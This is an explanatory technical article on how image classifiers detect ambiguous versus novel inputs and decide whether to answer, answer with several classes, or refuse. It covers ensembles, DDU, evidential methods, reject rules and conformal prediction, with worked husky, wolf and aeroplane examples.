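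Part of the variation comes from how hard the annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, including things a few dozen pixels wide that people could recognise only from context. They later limited the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. Even trained annotators made mistakes. In an earlier study of difficult images where the annotators and the AI model GPT-4o disagreed, the annotators accepted or added the model's answer about half the time.

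Many of the photographs in the 33.3% show several objects that are each easy to identify, so the figure is not the share that would puzzle an expert. It matters more for measuring accuracy, because a test that accepts only one label counts other correct answers as errors. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a study which found that nearly half of the remaining errors on images with several labels were valid alternatives.

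### Detecting ambiguity by varying the model and the image

Most collections have only one label per image, so some researchers look for ambiguity in the behaviour of models. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, train 25 equally good models on random resamples of the training data. They also make 99 variants of each input by moving it part of the way towards similar training examples. Every model classifies the original and its variants, which gives a grid of 2,500 predictions per input.

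RAD computes two scores from this grid, one for how much the models agree with each other and one for how consistently each model answers across the variants. Both scores correct for chance agreement, and the researchers count anything below 0.5 as low.

| Agreement between models | Stability of each model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The prediction is robust |
| Low | High | The models have drawn the boundary in different places, and more labels may help |
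| High | Low | The models share a boundary, and the input lies on it |
| Low | Low | Neither is reliable, and a person should decide |

An image of a husky could fall into the third row if all the models called the original a dog but most called many of the variants wolves. Someone who checked only the original would miss the change in labels.

To test RAD, the researchers rejected the most ambiguous inputs first and measured accuracy on the rest. Across 17 real datasets, RAD had an average rank of 1.97 among six methods, where 1 is best. Simple agreement between the models on the original input averaged 3.24, and entropy 5.06. RAD's lead over entropy was statistically significant, but its lead over simple agreement was not.

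There is little evidence that RAD works on photographs. All the models were decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, and the only image collection in the main tests was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. RAD's scores describe how particular models behave near their decision boundaries, and the researchers say that other models may flag different inputs. They did not compare the scores with human votes. In Singh and Pakrashi's experiment, networks trained on single labels agreed on most of the images that divided people, so RAD's first score could miss the same images. Its second score might catch some of them, but only if small changes to the image change the model's answer.

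## Telling novelty and ambiguity apart

A husky in fog and an aeroplane can both lower a classifier's top probability. The system needs to distinguish ambiguity from novelty to answer "dog or wolf" for the husky and refuse the aeroplane.

### Sixteen detectors on four kinds of input

Weiss and colleagues tested 16 detectors on different kinds of difficult images. Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images, so the researchers first built AmbiGuess to generate them.

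AmbiGuess uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers (here two) and then reconstruct the image from them. The researchers trained separate autoencoders for each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8. An extra training objective puts the 3s in one cluster and the 8s in another, with a gap between them. The autoencoder turns points in the gap into images that mix the two digits. Training on one pair at a time keeps other digits out of the gap. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the path from the 0s to the 7s might pass through the 4s.

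Another part of the network estimates how well each point fits the two clusters, which gives the image a label such as 55% for 3 and 45% for 8. The test set includes only images whose two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

Classifiers trained on similar ambiguous images chose the more probable digit only 53% of the time, but it was among their top two answers 98% of the time. Their top two answers were exactly the intended pair in 95% of cases, compared with 32% for classifiers trained only on ordinary digits. The generated images were thus unfamiliar to the second group as well as ambiguous, so Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous images in the training data to test for ambiguity alone.

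They then measured how well each detector separated ordinary test images from four other sets: ambiguous images, "invalid" images (clothing pictures for a digit classifier and digits for a clothing classifier), images with corruptions such as noise, and images with small alterations designed to fool the network. The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors on the first three sets.

| Detector | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: corrupted | Digits: invalid | Clothing: ambiguous | Clothing: corrupted | Clothing: invalid |
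|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Disagreement among 20 networks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

The largest softmax probability detected ambiguous images very well and invalid ones fairly well, so a low value could mean either. The Mahalanobis distance, which here measures how far an image's features are from those of the predicted class, detected invalid images almost perfectly. Ambiguous images usually had smaller distances than ordinary ones, perhaps because generated images vary less than real handwriting.

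These two scores complement each other. An image whose features are far from those of the training data is probably new, while one with typical features and a low top probability is probably ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues likewise conclude that developers need several different detectors.

A detector's performance can depend heavily on the data, as the autoencoder's results show. When trained on digits, it reconstructed clothing badly and so detected clothing perfectly. But its AUROC fell to chance when it was trained on clothing, because it could also reconstruct the simpler digits.

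The images in these tests are small, grey and simple. Some of the ambiguous ones are also unrealistic, since no real object is halfway between a shoe and a bag. The researchers compared each set only with ordinary images, so they did not directly measure how well a detector separates ambiguous images from invalid ones.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with photographs, trying to separate ImageNet pictures that have more than one valid label from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Scores based on the logits reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used ordinary ImageNet photographs as the known images, the largest softmax probability gave an average AUROC of about 0.80, though on different networks. Many of the pictures with more than one valid label show several clear objects and are not ambiguous like the husky, but they are still known images that a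 threshold on confidence would wrongly reject.

### Disagreement between networks

Researchers often divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and would remain even if the true class probabilities were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more training data can reduce. For classification, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) links aleatoric uncertainty to overlap between classes and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of training examples. The husky in fog illustrates class overlap, and the aeroplane illustrates a lack of training examples.

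Deep ensembles, whose networks start training from different random weights, offer a way to estimate both. Their predictions for an image satisfy

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

The left side measures total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

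Suppose two networks choose between dog and wolf:

| Image | Network A (dog, wolf) | Network B (dog, wolf) | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The average prediction is 50/50 for both images. Each network gives neither class a high probability for the husky, but for the aeroplane each gives a high probability to one class, and the networks differ on which. Training images of dogs and wolves barely constrain a network's output for an aeroplane, so different starting weights can lead to opposite answers.

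Either network alone would give the aeroplane an entropy of 0.056 and the husky 0.693, so the aeroplane would look like the clearer image. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that if two images have similar total entropy but the networks disagree more about one of them, at least one network must have lower entropy on that image than on the other. A single network's entropy for a new object can therefore be high or low, depending on the training run.

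In practice, networks also disagree about ambiguous images. If one network gives a husky a 0.3 probability of being a dog and another gives it 0.7, their disagreement is 0.082, even though both are unsure. In Weiss and colleagues' test on digits, disagreement detected ambiguous images almost as well as invalid ones, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.88 respectively. On clothing, it was less sensitive to ambiguity, with an AUROC of 0.57, but it was also worse at detecting invalid images, with an AUROC of 0.70.

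Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting new classes. If a model were trained on unlimited images of dogs, wolves and horses, only one setting of its parameters would remain plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty would then fall to zero for every image, including images of aeroplanes, even though aeroplanes would still be a new class.

They illustrated this with a linear layer that classified a fixed network's features as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks. As they added training data, the range of plausible parameters narrowed, and detection of new classes got worse until it was close to a single model's.

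The objection is most convincing for small models like this one. Deep networks are much more flexible, and many settings of their weights could label every dog, wolf and horse correctly but still give different answers for aeroplanes. Training on more images of dogs would not necessarily remove those differences. But separately trained networks may still agree about a new object, since they share an architecture and training images.

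A recent benchmark suggests that ensembles remain useful with large training sets. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty with ResNet-50 networks trained on over a million ImageNet images. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting textures and plants. The benchmark did not vary the amount of training data, so it doesn't test whether the advantage shrinks with more data.

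Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the two terms. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. With limited data, average entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and disagreement is only an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove. Both estimates can be very inaccurate. For example, two networks trained on too few images of wolves might both predict 50/50 for an obvious wolf. Their disagreement would be zero, even though more images of wolves would remove their uncertainty.

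Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty by applying it to 12 methods, including deep ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99 for some. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous training images, so networks have less to learn from. The researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. The actual correlation is higher, and an image that scores high on one measure almost always scores high on the other. An ensemble can therefore detect new objects well and still be poor at telling them from ambiguous ones.

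### Checking the features before the probabilities

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), Mukhoti and colleagues' method, needs only one network. It first measures how common an image's features are among the training images, using a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution for each class:

density of features z = sum over classes of (share of training images in the class) × (Gaussian density of z for the class)

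A low density means that the image is probably new, and the system ignores the softmax probabilities. If the density is high, the system checks the entropy of those probabilities. Low entropy indicates a clear image, and high entropy indicates an ambiguous one. The system checks density first because entropy can take almost any value for a new object.

Mukhoti and colleagues take class probabilities from the softmax layer, although the Gaussians could also supply them. They show that the Gaussian settings that best describe where the features lie are generally not the ones that give the best class probabilities.

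Density fails if the network gives new objects the same features as known ones, a problem called feature collapse. To reduce it, DDU encourages the network to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between images:

L × (distance between images) ≤ distance between features ≤ U × (distance between images)

If L is 0.5, two images that are 10 apart must have features at least 5 apart. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the image from changing the features a lot. The method uses residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. These constraints can keep an aeroplane's features away from those of dogs, but they help less with a coyote that looks like a wolf.

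Mukhoti and colleagues tested the idea on Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of ordinary and artificially ambiguous digits, with clothing pictures as the new images. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it was high for some clothing pictures and low for others. Density separated clothing from digits without overlap but did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones. In two older network designs without the constraints, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped.

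*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) still describes Dirty-MNIST as the main community standard for testing the two kinds of uncertainty, but according to Weiss and colleagues, 37% of the dataset's supposedly ambiguous digits have unambiguous labels. Its creators also selected the digits using networks' uncertainty estimates, which could favour detectors that work similarly.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can also help a developer choose which images to label. In one experiment, a network started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly requested labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by density gave 70% test accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, because labels kept going to ambiguous images.

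The benefit probably depends on having many ambiguous images in the pool. Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty was at least as good as epistemic uncertainty for choosing CIFAR-10 images, and they suggest that the difference may be small because few of those images are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues make a similar point about detection, where high total entropy usually means novelty if the test set contains hardly any ambiguous images, so the benchmark does not show the difference between entropy and novelty.

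DDU's results on photographs vary with the difficulty of the test. The next table compares its density score with the softmax entropy of a single network and the disagreement among the networks in an ensemble of five (three for ImageNet).

| Known images / new images | Softmax entropy | Ensemble disagreement | DDU density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
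| ImageNet / ImageNet-O (ResNet-50) | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.594 |

ImageNet-O contains new objects that an earlier ResNet-50 confidently mistook for known classes, so low scores are expected. But an AUROC of 0.594 is still too low for the first step to be reliable on such images.

In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, DDU came last of 18 methods at distinguishing ordinary ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. But classifiers should usually tolerate such corruptions, so a low score is not necessarily a fault. The Mahalanobis method came first, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared with stronger ones.

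The benchmark gives better support for combining a feature score with softmax. For almost all the methods, uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with how divided people were about ImageNet labels. Mahalanobis scores were unrelated to that disagreement, which makes them well suited to combining with a score that tracks it. The rank correlation between Mahalanobis scores and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was 0.15, far below the 0.78 or more between the two parts of the entropy formula.

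Medical images provide more evidence for such a combination. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with rulers or annotations. The table gives results for ResNet-18.

| Task | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
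|---|---|---|
| Detect rulers in skin photographs | 0.493 | 0.769 |
| Detect wrong diagnoses of skin photographs | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Detect annotations in ultrasound images | 0.558 | 0.771 |
| Detect wrong diagnoses of ultrasound images | 0.663 | 0.527 |

The distance was much better than softmax at detecting unfamiliar marks, but softmax was better at detecting errors, especially on ultrasound images. Covering a mark with pixels from elsewhere in the same image sometimes made the network less confident, so in those cases the mark had been raising the network's confidence.

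Anthony and Kamnitsas then used both scores, first rejecting images with unusual features and then those classified with low confidence. The remaining predictions were more accurate, and fewer came from images with marks, but the system rejected more images overall. This is only indirect evidence that the sequence separates novelty from ambiguity, because a misclassified image is not necessarily ambiguous.

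A simpler way to get both measures is to look at an image's nearest neighbours in feature space. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) treats disagreement among the labels of nearby training images as aleatoric uncertainty, and a large distance to all of them as epistemic uncertainty. A photo of a husky might have five dogs and five wolves close by, whereas a photo of an aeroplane should have no close neighbours.

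### Confusion and ignorance

Fan and colleagues train a network to report the two kinds of uncertainty directly. They replace softmax with a separate output for each class, its plausibility, which lies between 0 and 1. Plausibilities need not add up to one, so they can all be low for an aeroplane. From these numbers they compute

belief in class i = plausibility of i × product of (1 − plausibility) over the other classes

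ignorance = product of (1 − plausibility) over all classes

confusion = 1 − ignorance − sum of the beliefs

Each plausibility in the formulas can be read as the probability that the evidence supports that class, independently of the other classes. Belief in a class is then the probability that the evidence supports only that class. Ignorance is the probability that it supports none, and confusion is the probability that it supports two or more.

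| Image | Plausibility (dog, wolf, horse) | Belief in dog | Confusion | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.093 | 0.045 |
| Husky | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.216 | 0.598 | 0.054 |
| Aeroplane | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.729 |

Confusion can also be broken down by class. For the husky, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the total confusion of 0.598 comes from the pair "dog and wolf" alone.

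Fan and colleagues tested confusion on images the network had misclassified, checking whether confusion with the predicted class pointed to the correct class. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.634 for a measure based on softmax probabilities and 0.709 for the best alternative. On a small-image version of ImageNet it was 0.976, compared with 0.582 and 0.628. Classification accuracy was about the same as with softmax.

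They tested ignorance by adding new images to the CIFAR-10 test set and treating "unknown" as an eleventh class. On a score combining precision and recall across all classes, ignorance reached 80.5 with one collection of new images and 76.8 with another. Softmax scored about 64 with both, and the best earlier method scored 75.1 and 75.7.

These tests show that each measure is useful for its own task, but not that the two measures separate ambiguous images from new ones. Many misclassified images would be clear to a person, and Fan and colleagues did not compare confusion with human votes. They did find the expected pattern in artificial data with three overlapping groups of points. Confusion was high between the groups, and ignorance was high far from all of them.

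The scale of the two measures also varies with the network and the dataset, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The number of classes may be one reason. If each of 1,000 classes has a plausibility of just 0.01, there is hardly any evidence for any class, yet ignorance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and confusion is above 0.999. A network can avoid this by learning much smaller plausibilities, but a threshold that works for ten classes may not work for a thousand.

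A more basic criticism applies to the whole family of evidential deep learning methods. These networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, which DUL also uses, and treat larger parameters as more evidence. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) cites several papers that question whether a network can learn meaningful epistemic uncertainty from one label per image.

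The main part of Fan and colleagues' loss, for example, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's share of the Dirichlet parameters. For an image labelled "dog", parameters of 8, 1 and 1 for dog, wolf and horse give a loss of 0.22, and so do parameters of 80, 10 and 10. The label therefore can't determine how much evidence the network should output, so additional penalties have to determine it.

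Those penalties do not always separate confusion from ignorance either. If an image has plausibilities of 0.9 for dog, 0.9 for wolf and 0 for horse, confusion is 0.81 and ignorance is 0.01. If the plausibilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the two values swap. But both cases give a belief of 0.09 in dog and in wolf, and both give the same value for every term in the loss, whether the label is "dog" or "wolf". Labels on ambiguous training images therefore do not train the network to output confusion rather than ignorance. It probably learns the distinction from clear images, which link familiar features to high plausibility and their absence to low plausibility.

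Benchmarks of other evidential methods are discouraging. Hofman and colleagues found that two of them were among the worst at detecting textures and plants on ImageNet. Both also did worse than an ordinary network when the system could decline to label its most uncertain images. Mucsányi and colleagues had found that the same two methods were considerably better than others at giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. But the two methods also made more errors, and they lost this advantage on a measure that took accuracy into account. Neither benchmark included Fan and colleagues' method.

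Yoon and Kim's own method, MoDEX, is designed to distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting interpretations of it. They compare it to a court in which each class has an advocate. All the advocates share the same basic evidence, and each adds some weight for its own class. The network also estimates how plausible each advocate's case is. MoDEX then splits epistemic uncertainty into doubt within the advocates' opinions and disagreement between them. The researchers report the best results to date on several uncertainty benchmarks. But MoDEX still learns from single labels, and they say that the design encourages the division into shared evidence and advocacy but the training data don't specify it directly.

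In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains networks to assign belief to sets of classes, such as "dog or wolf", as well as to single classes. Ten classes form 1,013 possible sets of two or more, so the method selects a limited number of them before training. Manchingal reports that it detects out-of-distribution images better than traditional approaches do.

Coyotes remain a problem for all these methods. Several networks may all classify a coyote as a wolf, so their disagreement is low, and its features may lie among those of the training wolves, where density is high. If Fan and colleagues' network gives it plausibilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.8 for wolf and 0 for horse, confusion is 0.56 and ignorance only 0.06. The system would then answer "dog or wolf", which is right for the husky but wrong for the coyote. Tests that use clothing as the new class for a digit classifier cannot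 reveal this error.

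## Choosing between an answer, several answers and no answer

A system that acts on a classifier's scores has to choose whether to give an image one label, several or none. If the image could show either a husky or a wolf, the best choice depends partly on the consequences of each option. A wrong label does little harm in a photo album but may do a lot in a hospital.

### When refusing is cheaper than answering

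Suppose a wrong label costs 10, a right label costs nothing, and a refusal, which sends the image to a person, costs 1. If the top class has probability p of being right, answering costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. Answering is therefore at least as good as refusing when

10 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 0.9

Under Chow's rule, a system should answer only if the probability of its most likely label is at least 1 − (cost of a refusal / cost of an error). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with proposing this kind of cost-based model in 1970. Suppose an error costs 10. Labelling a clear dog with a probability of 0.94 has an expected cost of 0.6, which is less than the cost of a refusal, so the system should answer. For a husky with 0.49 for dog and 0.49 for wolf, either label has an expected cost of 5.1, which is more than the cost of a refusal, so the system should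 refuse.

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. In the earlier calibration example, the classifier gave half of the blurred photographs a confidence of 0.9 but labelled only 60% of those correctly. Chow's rule would accept them at an average loss of 4, four times the loss from refusing.

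New classes cause a more basic problem because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of showing something unknown, 9.4% a dog, 0.5% a wolf and 0.1% a horse. Even a perfect network would output 0.94 for dog, 0.05 for wolf and 0.01 for horse. Chow's rule accepts the image with an apparent expected loss of 0.6, but if labelling an unknown object also carries a loss of 10, the true expected loss is 9.1.

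*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that a threshold on the top probability can give arbitrarily bad decisions when new classes appear. In one example, all the known classes are equally probable. If there are three known classes, the top probability is one third whether the chance of a new class is 1% or 99%.

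High confidence can even be a sign of novelty. Suppose two images each have a true probability of 0.45 of showing a dog. If softmax gives dog 0.5 for the first image, the chance that the image shows any known class is 0.45 / 0.5 = 90%. If softmax gives dog 0.9 for the second, that chance is only 0.45 / 0.9 = 50%. These cases are constructed, and in most of the benchmarks described earlier a low top probability was a usable sign of novelty. But they show that no threshold makes the rule safe in general.

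### Adding the chance of a new class

Selective classification with OOD detection is the task of refusing both new classes and known images that the classifier would probably get wrong. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for given costs. If labelling a new object costs 10 and refusing it costs nothing, the system should refuse when

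10 × (1 − p) + 10 × π / (1 − π) × g > 1

Here π is the share of images seen in use that belong to new classes, and g is how many times more likely the image is among new-class images than among known-class ones. The table applies the rule to four images with invented values of p and g.

| Image | p | g | Left side if π = 10% | Left side if π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.61: answer | 0.60: answer |
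| Husky | 0.49 | 0.01 | 5.11: refuse | 5.10: refuse |
| Aeroplane | 0.94 | 50 | 56.2: refuse | 5.65: refuse |
| Coyote | 0.95 (wolf) | 1 | 1.61: refuse | 0.60: answer |

The aeroplane's high g outweighs the classifier's confidence in its label. The coyote looks as much like a known class as a new one, so the right decision depends on how often new classes appear. If they are rare, the best rule wrongly accepts the coyote as a known class, because refusing every animal that looks like it would mean refusing too many wolves.

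A developer can estimate p, but not g, from the known classes. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no method trained only on known-class images is guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every possible kind of new image. This fits the earlier point that known images contain no information about new ones. The theorem doesn't rule out success under stronger assumptions about the new images.

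Their own method, POSCOD, also uses unlabelled images recorded while the system is in use, which mix known and new classes. It trains a second classifier to tell this mixture from the original training images. If the two sets are equally large and half of the mixture is new, then

g = 2 × (probability of mixture / probability of training set) − 1

A kind of image that occurs only among the known classes is half as common in the mixture as in the training set, so the ratio is 0.5 and g is 0. If the second classifier gives an image a 0.9 probability of coming from the mixture, the ratio is 9 and g is 17. POSCOD also estimates the share of new images in the mixture.

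The test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each share of known images that the system might have to accept, the score is the average of the error rate on the accepted known images and the share of new images accepted. The table gives the mean score over all these shares, so lower is better.

| New images | Softmax alone | Softmax and ASH | g alone | Softmax and g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5% | 18.7% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
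| NINCO | 13.6% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| iNaturalist plants | 9.4% | 6.8% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| Textures | 12.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 11.1% | 8.7% | 15.7% | 6.5% |

On four of the five collections, g alone did worse than softmax alone, because it isn't designed to find known images that the classifier gets wrong. The combination did best on all five, as the theory predicts. However, POSCOD had trained on other images from the same collection as its test images, while softmax and ASH had not. The results therefore apply only when the system has already encountered the same kinds of new object.

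### Risk-coverage curves

How often a system refuses to answer depends on its threshold, so a fair comparison needs to include every threshold. A risk-coverage curve does this by plotting a system's error rate on the images it answers (risk) against the share of images it answers (coverage).

Suppose a classifier labels ten images, and we rank the labels from most to least confident. The sixth, ninth and tenth labels are wrong.

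| Images answered | Coverage | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The average risk over all ten levels of coverage is 0.096, which estimates the area under the curve. Random ranking would give 0.30 on average. A perfect ranking, with the three errors in the last places, would still give 0.065, because the area also depends on the classifier's accuracy at full coverage. A system can therefore have a smaller area just because it labels more inputs correctly, even if it is no better at choosing which ones to refuse. The curves of two systems can also cross, so a hospital that can send only 10% of its scans to a doctor should compare the systems at 90% coverage.

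When a test includes new classes, giving any label to an image from one of them also counts as an error. Narasimhan and colleagues gave such errors three times the weight of wrong labels on known images. They combined softmax with existing novelty scores, used no new images for training, and tested the result on ImageNet with eight collections of new images. One version, which like ViM used the part of an image's features outside the usual directions, clearly improved on other methods for five of the collections. For pictures of celebrities, the area fell from 0.241 with softmax alone to 0.145, but for ImageNet-O it rose from 0.325 to 0.378.

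Another experiment used different kinds of new images in training and in testing. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the new test images, a version trained on a mixture that included varied web images had an area of 0.289. The version that used only known images and the ViM-like score did better, at 0.204. On textures, the version trained on the mixture did better, at 0.249 against 0.461.

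### Answers with several classes

Answering "dog or wolf" for the husky keeps information that a refusal would discard, but it has a cost, because someone may have to check both possibilities. Suppose each class after the first adds 0.6 to the cost, while a wrong answer still costs 10 and a refusal 1. The expected costs are then:

| Probabilities (dog, wolf, horse) | One class | Two classes | Three classes | Refusal |
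|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Husky (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 5.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Even split (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 6.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1 |

The choices with the lowest calculated loss are "dog" for the clear dog, "dog or wolf" for the husky and a refusal for the even split. The calculation again assumes that the image shows a known class. A coyote with the husky's probabilities would get "dog or wolf", with an actual loss of 10.6, so the system still needs a novelty score. If the classes form a tree, the system can also answer with a broader class.

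Many systems use top-K classification, which returns the K most probable classes for every image, often five. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (Lorieul, Joly and Shasha, 2021) compares this with average-K classification, where the number of classes returned varies between images but averages K.

Suppose K is 2 and there are only two images, a clear photo of a dog with class probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and a blurred photo of an animal with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Top-2 returns two classes for each image, so it misses the right class 1% of the time for the dog and 25% of the time for the blurred animal, or 13% on average. An average-2 system can return the same total of four classes but use one for the dog and three for the blurred animal. It then misses the right class 2% of the time for the dog and never for the blurred animal, or 1% on average.

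The best average-K rule returns every class whose probability is above a single threshold, which the developer sets so that answers contain K classes on average. Adding a class to an answer raises the chance of including the right class by the added class's probability. Because the average limits how many classes can be returned in total, the rule should pick the highest probabilities across all images. If all images are equally ambiguous, varying the number of classes per image has no benefit over always returning K.

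Lorieul and colleagues prove that average-K is never worse than top-K when the probabilities are exactly right, and they found the same in experiments with estimated probabilities. An overconfident network could still do badly, because it would return only one class for a husky that could be a dog or a wolf. Their analysis also assumes that each image has a single right answer, so it applies to the husky but not to a desk with both a monitor and a keyboard, where both labels are correct.

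An older approach returns several classes when the training data don't settle which one is best. In *Robust Texture Recognition Using Credal Classifiers*, Corani, Giusti and colleagues (2010) sorted images of surfaces into 24 textures using naive Bayes, a simple method that combines the training counts with an assumed starting probability for each class. Their credal version tries a range of starting probabilities and drops a class only if some other class is more probable under all of them.

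The credal classifier gave more than one class for about 5% of the images, with an average of 2.5 classes for each. The ordinary classifier labelled only 56% of these images correctly, compared with 94% of the rest. The credal answers contained the right texture about 85% of the time. A factory could use an answer with several classes directly, for example by choosing a treatment that fixes either of two possible surface defects.

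A simple probability threshold would have missed many of these images, because naive Bayes often gives its top class a probability above 0.95 even when little evidence supports it. But starting assumptions matter less as training data grow, so with enough photographs of foggy huskies and wolves, the credal classifier could return only the slightly more common class, even though the image is as ambiguous as before.

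### Conformal prediction

Average-K fixes the average number of classes per answer, but not the error rate. In conformal prediction, the developer instead chooses how often the answer, called a prediction set, should contain the right class, say 90% of the time. The number of classes in the set follows from that choice.

The method needs labelled images that played no part in training, called calibration images. With 99 of them, a common version works like this:

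1. Run the classifier on each calibration image and compute a score of 1 − (probability of the correct class). A dog that gets 0.94 for dog scores 0.06, and a dog that gets only 0.3 scores 0.7.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, compute 1 − (probability of the class) for every class, and include each class whose result is no higher than the threshold.

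If the 90th smallest score is 0.6, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.4. The clear dog gets "dog", and the husky gets "dog or wolf". An image with three equal probabilities gets an empty set, which a system could treat as a refusal. Empty sets don't reliably detect new classes, though, since an aeroplane with a probability of 0.94 for dog gets the set "dog".

The 90th score is the right one because the new image makes 100 in all. If it comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 90 lowest with a probability of 90%, and in that case the set includes the correct class. For n calibration images and an accepted error rate α, the guarantee is

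probability that the set contains the correct class ≥ 1 − α

If no scores are tied, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91% here. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, because a worse classifier gets a looser threshold.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 images is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The 90% is an average over possible calibration images as well as new ones, so a system calibrated on one set of 99 will often have a true coverage about three percentage points above or below 90%.

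The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of image separately. If one image in nine is ambiguous, a system could include the right class in its set for 95% of the clear images and only 50% of the ambiguous ones and still average 90%. The ambiguous images may be the ones where a doctor most needs the set to include the right class.

### Where the guarantee breaks

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability. If the calibration photos show dogs in clear daylight and the new photos show dogs in fog, the network may give "dog" a probability below 0.4 in many of the new photos, and their prediction sets will omit it. If this happens in 30% of the new photos, coverage is 70%, and nothing in the output indicates this.

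The simplest fix is to label new calibration images taken in fog. If labels are too expensive, a developer can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new conditions, but this requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of image has become.

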